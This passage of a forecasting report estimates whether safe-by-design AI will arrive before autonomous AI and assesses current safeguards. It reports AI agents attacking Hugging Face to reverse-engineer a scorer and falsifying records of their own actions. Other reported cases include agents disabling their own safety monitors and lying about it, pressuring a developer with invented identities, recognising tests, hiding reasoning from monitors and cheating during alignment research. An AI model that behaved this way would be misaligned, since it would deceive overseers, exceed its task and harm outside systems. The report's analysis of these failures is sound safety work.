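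LawZero plans to continue training an existing model, which could help measure how much its safety method reduces capability. But Bengio says that in early experiments, most of the openly available models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. A drop in score could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the safety method. Researchers could isolate the method's effect by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training and comparing the two.

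### Dates for each threshold

The ranges below are judgements. Each is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the date, assuming somebody eventually meets the threshold.

| Threshold | Range | Central estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design with conditional proof | Met on 2 July 2026 | – | LawZero's paper |
| Working prototype | Mid-2027 to end of 2029 | Early 2028 | LawZero's schedule and government funding |
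| Guaranteed system in one real domain | 2028 to 2034 | 2030 | Cheaper proofs, and ARIA's move away from physical industries |
| General system close to the frontier | 2029 to 2038 | 2032 | The catch-up calculation and the need for an outside funder |
| Adoption for most high-risk uses | 2031 to 2045 | 2037 | ARIA's doubts about agreement on gatekeepers |

The range for a working prototype is the best supported, because LawZero has funding, a stated plan and a design that reuses existing methods. The central estimate is later than LawZero's date because the threshold requires developers to run the system and test the assumptions behind the proof. A guardrail built from another developer's model could be useful in 2027 without meeting that threshold.

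A guaranteed system in one domain could most plausibly arrive at the early end of the range in a field such as supply-chain planning, where the AI recommends an action and people have time to check the result. A grid controller would probably come later. ARIA says that directly proving a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible, and it is relying on certificates, which researchers have so far found only for systems with a few variables. The verified software that ARIA expects to fund in 2027 would be a real advance, but it wouldn't meet this threshold because it is ordinary code that AI helped to write.

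The range for a general system starts in 2029. Meeting that date would require LawZero to have convincing results by late 2027 or early 2028, a company or government to commit billions within months, and the full-scale training to work almost at once. The safety argument would also have to cover agents, which LawZero's published proof doesn't. At a more ordinary pace, with a year or two to persuade funders and another two to build and test the system, it would arrive in the early 2030s. There is a substantial chance that nobody ever meets this threshold, because a programme on a fixed budget falls further behind as long as the companies increase theirs.

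The adoption dates are the weakest estimates. They rest on ARIA's opinion about international agreement and on how long regulated industries usually take to replace equipment. A serious accident could lead governments to require guarantees much sooner, but only for uses where a system that could provide them already existed.

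## Turning the two estimates into a probability

If a forecaster's median estimates are three years for capable autonomous AI and eight years for a competitive safe design, autonomous AI probably comes first. How probable this is depends on the uncertainty in each estimate. If the forecaster is 95% sure that each wait is within a factor of 1.5 of its median, the safe design has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of coming first. If the forecaster is 95% sure only that each wait is within a factor of ten of its median, the chance is 28%.

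### The procedure

1. Fix an arrival threshold for each kind of AI and choose a probability distribution for each date.
2. Estimate the correlation between the dates, meaning how far an early or late arrival of one goes with an early or late arrival of the other.
3. Calculate the chance that one date falls before the other.
4. Change the inputs one at a time to see which of them moves the answer.

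A lognormal distribution is a convenient choice for the wait until each kind of AI arrives, because it rules out negative waits and allows for delays much longer than the median. Its two parameters are the median, m, and the log-spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait. There is an 80% chance that the wait lies between m/e^(1.28σ) and m × e^(1.28σ). A forecaster who starts from an 80% range can calculate σ as ln(longest/shortest)/2.56.

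The inputs below are illustrative. Autonomous AI counts as having arrived once it can carry out whole AI research projects without human direction, and safe-by-design AI once a general system of that design is close to the frontier.

| | Median wait | Log-spread | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | 3 years | 0.6 | 1.4 to 6.5 years |
| Competitive safe design | 8 years | 0.8 | 2.9 to 22 years |

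The safe design comes first if the logarithm of its wait is smaller than the logarithm of the wait for autonomous AI. Both logarithms follow a bell curve and, if they vary jointly in the standard way, so does the difference between them. This gives

P(safe first) = Φ( ln(m_A/m_S) / √(σ_A² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Aσ_S) )

where A stands for autonomous AI, S for the safe design and ρ for the correlation between the logarithms. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and any spreadsheet can calculate it.

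If the dates are independent, ρ is zero. The numerator is ln(3/8) = −0.98 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(−0.98) is 0.16, so the safe design has a 16% chance of coming first.

### Correlation and shared speed-ups

At a correlation of 0.5, the denominator shrinks to 0.72 and the chance that the safe design comes first falls to 9%. Coming first usually requires both slow progress on agents and fast progress on safety, and a positive correlation makes that combination rarer.

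Nobody has measured this correlation, but a forecaster can estimate it by asking how much longer the safe design would take if autonomous AI took twice as long as expected. With these log-spreads, an answer of about 60% longer corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

Cheaper chips and better programming tools help both kinds of AI, which makes the correlation positive. Competition for the same resources pushes it down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If competition dominated and the correlation were −0.5, the chance would be 21%.

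A rare, drastic event, such as governments halting frontier training, is better modeled as a separate scenario than through a single correlation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a halt that moves the autonomous median to ten years and leaves the safe design's at eight. The safe design then comes first 59% of the time in that scenario and 16% of the time otherwise, for an overall probability of 25%.

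If AI makes all research twice as fast, safety research is no more likely to catch up. The medians fall from 3 and 8 years to 1.5 and 4, but their ratio stays the same, so the chance that safe-by-design AI arrives first is still 16%. The gap between the medians shrinks from five years to two and a half, which may matter a great deal to people living through it.

AI will change which arrives first only if it helps safety work more than capability work, and it may help capability work more. In Gan's main scenario, the same computing power produces capability research ten times as fast when AI surpasses top human experts as when AI first automates software engineering, while the yield of safety research doesn't rise with capability. Gan also considers scenarios where it does rise, and the low cost of machine-written proofs is a reason to take those scenarios seriously for safe-by-design AI.

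A speed-up in work on the safe design does not change the 16% if it begins only when autonomous AI crosses the threshold. Suppose autonomous AI arrives in year three, with five years of work left on the safe design, and then makes that work ten times faster. The safe design still arrives second, six months later instead of five years later.

AI assistance is also easy to count twice. A forecaster may have chosen 8 years for the safe design because they expect AI to write most of the proofs. Halving that figure to allow for AI counts the same help again, and raises the chance that the safe design arrives first from 16% to 39%. Cutting the autonomous median from 3 years to 1.5 because AI now speeds up AI research would be the same mistake, and would lower the chance from 16% to 5%.

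### Which inputs move the answer

Each row changes only the inputs it names. The dates are independent except in the two rows that give a correlation.

| Change to the example | Chance that the safe design comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 21% |
| Autonomous median of 5 years | 32% |
| Safe median of 4 years | 39% |
| Autonomous median of 5 years and safe median of 4 years | 59% |
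| Both medians halved | 16% |
| Autonomous log-spread of 1.45 | 28% |

The medians matter most, and they enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling the wait for autonomous AI to six years would have the same effect as halving the wait for the safe design. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on whichever median could more easily be wrong by a factor of two. In this example that is probably the one for the safe design, which isn't based on a measured trend.

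The log-spread of 1.45 in the last row comes from a Metaculus forecast. On 26 October 2026, users' median date for the first general AI system, by the harder definition, was 8 November 2030. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, or from 1.4 to 10 years away. The divisor for a range that covers the middle half is 1.35 instead of 2.56, so the log-spread is ln(10/1.4)/1.35, or about 1.45.

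That spread is much wider than 0.6, partly because the forecast combines people who disagree and partly because the definition includes a model car. A wider spread moves the chance towards 50%, the right answer for someone who knows nothing about either date. A rise from 16% to 28% for this reason reflects more uncertainty about when capable agents will arrive, not evidence that safe-by-design AI will arrive sooner.

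A forecaster who borrows a published distribution also has to check that all of it lies in the future. On the same day, a quarter of the probability for "weakly general AI" lay before 23 September 2026, a date already more than a month past. Some users may have thought a qualifying system already existed, and others may not have updated their forecasts. A lognormal wait that starts today can't represent either group's forecasts, so before using the rest of the distribution, the forecaster has to decide whether the threshold has been met.

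### If the safe design never arrives

Both lognormal curves assume that the event eventually happens. This is doubtful for a general safe-by-design system, which may never get funding.

If p is the chance that the safe design ever arrives, and p doesn't depend on when autonomous AI arrives, the answer becomes p × 16%. A 30% chance that it never arrives lowers the result to 11%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 8%. Autonomous AI might never cross its threshold either, perhaps because governments ban it permanently. If q is the chance of that,

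P(safe first) = p × [(1 − q) × 16% + q]

With p at 70% and q at 5%, the result is 14%. The small chance that autonomous AI never arrives cancels about half the effect of the much larger chance that the safe design never arrives, because if autonomous AI never arrives, a safe design that does is certain to be first.

The eight-year median is conditional on the safe design eventually arriving. With a 30% chance that it never does, the unconditional median (the date by which there is an even chance that it has arrived) is 12.6 years away. Either figure is usable, but entering 12.6 years into the formula as an ordinary lognormal median and then multiplying the result by 70% counts the risk of failure twice, which gives 5% instead of 11%.

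Published dates are often conditional in less obvious ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. A research group's date for its own system usually assumes that the group gets funding. If the chance of funding is only even, the forecaster has to include that in p.

### A guaranteed system in a single domain

The chance is much higher if the safe-by-design threshold is a guaranteed system in one real domain, such as supply-chain planning. The estimate for that was 2030, with a range from 2028 to 2034. Counting from December 2026 to the middle of each year gives a median wait of 3.5 years and a log-spread of about 0.6. If autonomous AI keeps its illustrative median of 3 years,

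P(guaranteed system first) = Φ( ln(3/3.5) / √(0.36 + 0.36) ) = Φ(−0.18) = 43%

A correlation of 0.5 lowers this to 40%. The correlation matters less than before because the medians are so close. A 10% chance that nobody ever builds such a system lowers the figure that assumes independence to 39%.

The same conversion can be applied to the general system, in place of the illustrative eight years. The earlier estimate of 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038, gives a median wait of 5.5 years and a log-spread of about 0.6. The chance that the general system comes first is then 24%, or 17% if there is a 30% chance that the system never arrives.

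The 43% for a single domain offers little reassurance to someone worried about agents designing their successors, because a supply-chain planner with safety guarantees can't take over that design work.

### Published forecasts of the order

The published forecasts nearest to this question measure something else, and none deserves much weight as a forecast of whether safe-by-design AI comes first. The closest is Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, which is about solving it before "weak" AGI. Users gave this a 10% chance in April 2022 and a 1% chance by about September 2024. An undated reading from 212 forecasters also has a median of 1%, but its mean is 4.5%, so at least a few of them gave much higher chances.

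This doesn't contradict the 16% in the worked example, because the Metaculus question has a stricter test and an earlier deadline. The fall from 10% to 1% may be due as much to earlier expected dates for AGI as to disappointment with safety research.

A solution could still come between AGI and superintelligence, but in 2022 Metaculus users expected that gap to last only about six months. In October 2026, the median forecast on a similar Metaculus question was 28 months, with the middle half of the 357 forecasts ranging from about 8 months to almost 10 years.

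A more hopeful figure comes from Haifisch's Metaculus question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence*. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In about September 2024, 149 forecasters gave a median chance of 77% that the oracle would come first. LawZero's predictor would be a kind of oracle, but most oracles would not be safe by design. A company could build one by ordinary training, without any argument about whether it has hidden goals. The forecast also predates most of the recent progress in agents.

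Two other Metaculus questions concern alignment by a fixed date. NMorrison's question is whether OpenAI will announce a solution by 30 June 2027, and in June 2026, 218 forecasters put the chance at 1%. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts* (2025) is about the share of experts surveyed in 2029 who will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The median forecast fell from an early 31%, with 33 forecasters, to 20% by June 2026, with 37. That 20% is a predicted share of experts, not the probability that alignment will be solved.

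Surveys of researchers don't answer the question directly either. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers generally didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, although most didn't expect AGI within five years. They were more excited about testing models and studying their internal workings than about theoretical approaches, including provably safe architectures.

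These answers are on a five-point scale of agreement, so they don't give a probability. They also predate LawZero and most of the progress in machine-written proofs. AE Studio, which ran the survey, now says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers think today's methods will solve alignment before AGI. It gives no source for the figure, and it sells research on alignment approaches it considers neglected.

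### How precise the answer can be

The inputs aren't precise enough to justify even two digits in the resulting probability. Between late July and late October 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from October 2032 to November 2030. A forecaster who used that median as the arrival date for autonomous AI, and kept the example's other inputs, would have lowered their probability from 40% to 25%. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI also moved, from June 2028 earlier in the year to September 2027 by October.

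The date for the safe design is even harder to estimate because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments instead of data. On that fit, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17 months to cut the strongest model's risk of causing a catastrophe to roughly 1% a month. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34 months.

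Suppose the eight-year wait for a safe design depends on productivity in the same way. If the research is twice as productive as the forecaster thinks, the wait is four years and the chance that the safe design comes first is 39%. If it is half as productive, the wait is 16 years and the chance is 5%. A forecaster who can't rule out either case should report something like "probably between 5% and 40%", along with the thresholds, medians, spreads and correlation used to calculate it, so that others can replace the inputs they disagree with.

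## Judging safeguards on autonomous AI in the meantime

If safe-by-design AI has only a 5% to 40% chance of arriving first, people will probably have to rely on ordinary safeguards for some years. Developers train agents to respect limits, test them before release, monitor them in use and restrict access to their most dangerous abilities. If these measures work well enough, it matters little which kind of AI arrives first.

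### The developers' case

The best evidence for this view is that a more capable model can behave better than the one before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

| How often the model did this in testing | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second AI that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
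| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted beside a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training finished, and it says it didn't train Astra on imitations of the third. So the results are good evidence that better behaviour carries over to at least some unfamiliar situations.

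OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, and let each model take the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged 73 actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, but none as part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra, however, searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

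OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. A monitor now reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, inside or outside the company. OpenAI also restricts Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, because it rates the model "Critical" in that field. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It does not measure how likely Astra is to do this unprompted.

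Anthropic rates that likelihood more directly, as "alignment risk". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, Anthropic rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic again rated the risk very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

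Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out the kind of argument behind such ratings. It claims that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests found none, and that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The last claim is based partly on the model being unreliable on complex tasks, so the support for it weakens as agents improve.

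A better-behaved model can also pose a greater risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model both the best-aligned it had released and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often but could do more harm when it did. Halving the failure rate leaves the expected harm unchanged if each failure does twice as much damage, or if people give agents twice as many tasks.

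### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

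Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that nobody could have solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so the attack did not improve their scores.

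Agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which is a problem for every safeguard that relies on such records.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face gave a milder reading in Fortune (2026), saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The evidence does suggest cheating on a test more than hostility. But damage to a power grid would be just as serious if the agent that caused it was only pursuing a better score.

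METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals it describes.

### Later disclosures

Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that by 20 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had between them disclosed five cases in which agents left a test environment and reached outside organisations' systems. Cross also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw agents take unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that in one case, an agent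 tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

More cases came out in October. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that the developers were real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to do this. In a less serious case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam.

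OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Readers can infer little about the failure rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how serious the incidents were.

Most of the cases described in detail happened during tests, often with safeguards removed, but two at OpenAI happened during ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring.

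Incidents like this could be expected from the results of OpenAI's own replay, which had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company whose staff gave Astra 100,000 such tasks a week should expect about 60 serious failures a week, even though the model is better behaved than its predecessor.

### Models that recognise tests

In the replayed tasks, remarks about possibly being in a test appeared in Astra's written reasoning 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such remarks in 50.6% of its samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

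OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's better results. When it left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it would miss any task in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

A model can also misbehave *because* it treats its environment as simulated. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated world where earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet off limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real inaccuracies in it. The 60 runs are much less worrying if Astra attacks only when the environment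 really is simulated, but AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their task.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitors work best when a model writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought than Sol does, has more control over what it writes there, and can do more without writing anything. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Even monitors that also saw the model's actions did worse than they had with Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

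OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning. It also says that actions alone would reveal many kinds of severe misbehaviour. Deliberately poor work on safety research is harder to detect because it can look just like an honest mistake, and it is the most important case for anyone worried about agents designing their successors.

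Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, calling the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI replied that it hadn't deliberately made Astra write less. Von Arx's comparison is reasonable, since METR worked out the agents' motives in July largely by reading about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact. OpenAI says that if the decline continues, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

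### Whether patching can keep up

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames this behavior on how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, then learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. It then behaves as if it were seeking those rewards, and a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to get them. He therefore thinks the behavior could get worse as models become more capable, unless companies change the principles of training.

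If he is right, patching cannot keep up, because each patch closes one route while further training makes the model better at finding others. The July incident fits this account. OpenAI had repaired the affected service after an outage, which happened to wipe an earlier message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced cheating by probing for hidden files and evaluation code, and that this cheating had increased during the run.

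The developers reply that people found, contained and learned from the incidents. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

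OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible. This goes beyond patching, and Astra's results suggest that such training can help. Bengio would presumably answer that the people and programs assigning the rewards can be fooled, so a model may learn only to look restrained.

The reply is weaker on detection. OpenAI staff noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. It also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success on the old transcripts is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure. OpenAI's claim that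 its existing product safeguards would have prevented the breach is better evidence, because nobody designed those around the incident. But METR didn't check that claim, and the safeguards couldn't help in the test because nobody had switched them on.

The Decoder reports that METR has since urged investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes reliably address the root causes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges increased uncertainty after the disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

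ARIA treats whether frontier models can be steered through 2030 as an open question, and is also watching whether alignment methods still work after large advances in capability. The central estimate for a general safe-by-design system is 2032, so ordinary safeguards would have to keep working for longer than ARIA is willing to assume they will.

### What test results can support

Suppose the grid operator tests an agent in 1,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous action. If the chance of a dangerous action in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. In general, n trials without a dangerous action give a 95% upper limit on p of roughly 3/n.

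The operator's limit for hospitals was one in ten million per hour. Supporting that by testing alone would take 30 million clean hours, or about 3,400 years. A simulator can produce those hours much faster, but then the result depends on the simulator, just as a proof depends on its world model.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. In 20,000 of Apollo's runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. That supports a rate below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, 11 times the limit. Similarly, Astra never attacked the planted system in OpenAI's test but went after outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs with the less explicit instructions. OpenAI warns in the system card that a rate of zero in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

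Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 1,000 trials are variations on 20 scenarios, and the agent does the same thing in every variation, the operator effectively has 20 trials and a limit of 14%. If the agent behaves well in half the trials because it recognises them as tests, the other 500 support a limit of 0.6%.

An operator who can get both a proven bound and test results should use both. The bound covers even cases that nobody has tried, but only within its model. Testing can reveal faults that the model omits if they appear in the conditions that somebody thought to test.

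Adding layers of safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task in 1,600 and a monitor catches 90% of the errors. One in 16,000 tasks then ends in an uncaught error. A second, independent monitor of the same quality would reduce this to one in 160,000. But if half the errors each monitor misses are ones neither could catch, the second monitor would reduce it only to about one in 30,000.

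Monitors are likely to share weaknesses of this kind. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, every monitor that reads that reasoning becomes less effective, and an agent with permission to edit the monitoring software could disable several monitors at once. Keeping the controls for the switches out of the agent's reach, or adding a differently trained guardrail such as Scientist AI, would probably help the operator more than adding a third monitor of the same type.

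How reliable the layers of safeguards must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A software company that can restore deleted files from a backup may reasonably accept one uncaught error in 16,000 tasks, and it matters little to that company which kind of AI arrives first. A laboratory that lets agents design their successors can tolerate far fewer undetected flaws, and no test so far supports a failure rate that low.

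## Choosing measures that let safety engineering keep pace

Companies, governments and funders can speed up the arrival of a safe design, delay capable agents, or let development continue only with enough evidence of safety. For each measure, a forecaster should ask which date it moves and by how much, who has to act, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. In the earlier worked example, which gives a rough scale for these effects, the median wait is three years for autonomous AI and eight for a competitive safe design, and the safe design has a 16% chance of coming first.

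### AI that does safety research

If AI can do much of the research, a safe design could arrive sooner without a large new staff. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The study came out of Anthropic in August. For each failure, the process was the same:

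1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a way to retrain a small open model. They describe the method in a short paper before they see any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores it and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
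5. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closes. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which penalises methods with uneven results. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 81% of one gap and 1% of the other would score 9%.

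According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The average scores overstate the agents' advantage over people. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from six experienced researchers, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The researchers had up to eight hours to design a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. The difference in cost is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

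In the experiment closest to AI aligning its own successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, this closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version already had some of that training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Sonnet 5 is also only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index, or less than two months of progress at Epoch's estimated rate. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

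The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports as successes came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, though later models may not.

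These agents improved ordinary alignment and weren't used to develop a safe-by-design system. Similar agents could help LawZero run its planned experiments on small models, but it would still need funding for a full-scale one. If AI made a quarter of the remaining work ten times faster, the eight-year wait would fall to 6.2 years, and the chance that the safe design comes first would rise from 16% to 23%. If AI made half the work ten times faster, the wait would be 4.4 years and the chance 35%. These gains shouldn't be counted again if the eight-year estimate already allowed for AI's help.

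### Which research untrusted AI can do

Bengio's warning against letting untrusted AI design its successors seems to rule out much of this. He told Wiblin that people should set the bar "really, really high" for allowing it. Wiblin thought companies would most likely automate AI research anyway and feel reassured because an AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing. The August study has the same weakness, because its research agents and their monitor were the same model.

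Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even an AI with no hidden plan can mislead the people who rely on its research. They consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. Some of the work involves what they call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where people can tell whether the answer is right. Other tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a much stronger model, have no clear test, and people often misjudge them. If developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

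Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong once in ten billion cases. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, all ten could be wrong 5% of the time. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same assumptions.

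Bengio's warning is therefore strongest where someone has to trust the AI's judgement, and much weaker where a proof checker can verify the whole result. The grid operator could let an untrusted AI write the switching software and its proof, but shouldn't let it decide which harms the specification covers or whether the evidence for a new agent is strong enough.

Capability research includes more easily checked work than safety research does. A company can run a benchmark to see whether its model has improved, but it can't put a model in charge of a real power grid to find out whether it would cause a disaster. Unless companies devote more of their agents' time to safety, automated research will probably advance capabilities more than safety.

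### More money and staff, and narrower systems

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, dated 8 October, Bengio (2026) appealed to the staff of those companies to work on safety elsewhere. He wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions of dollars on top of the money from Canada and Germany, but lacked time and people. If meeting those needs brought the safe design's median arrival forward from eight years to six, its chance of arriving first would rise from 16% to 24%. The appeal contains no evidence that extra staff would have so large an effect.

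The appeal could also backfire. Bengio acknowledges that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. If those who worry most about safety leave, the companies lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous training run. His argument for leaving is stronger for engineers who make models more capable, since their departure would help LawZero and slow its competitors slightly.

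Starting with narrow systems makes the goal easier to reach. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark proposes that countries push ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and allow AGI only once its developers can give quantitative safety guarantees. He compares this with the approval of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. A regulator could require such guarantees for grid controllers without waiting for a treaty. However, ARIA's move away from physical industries gives regulators fewer public demonstrations to learn from.

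Narrow systems could reduce dependence on general agents, but customers may still choose a general agent because it is cheaper than buying a separate guaranteed system for each job. This measure therefore works best where a regulator already controls what people can install.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

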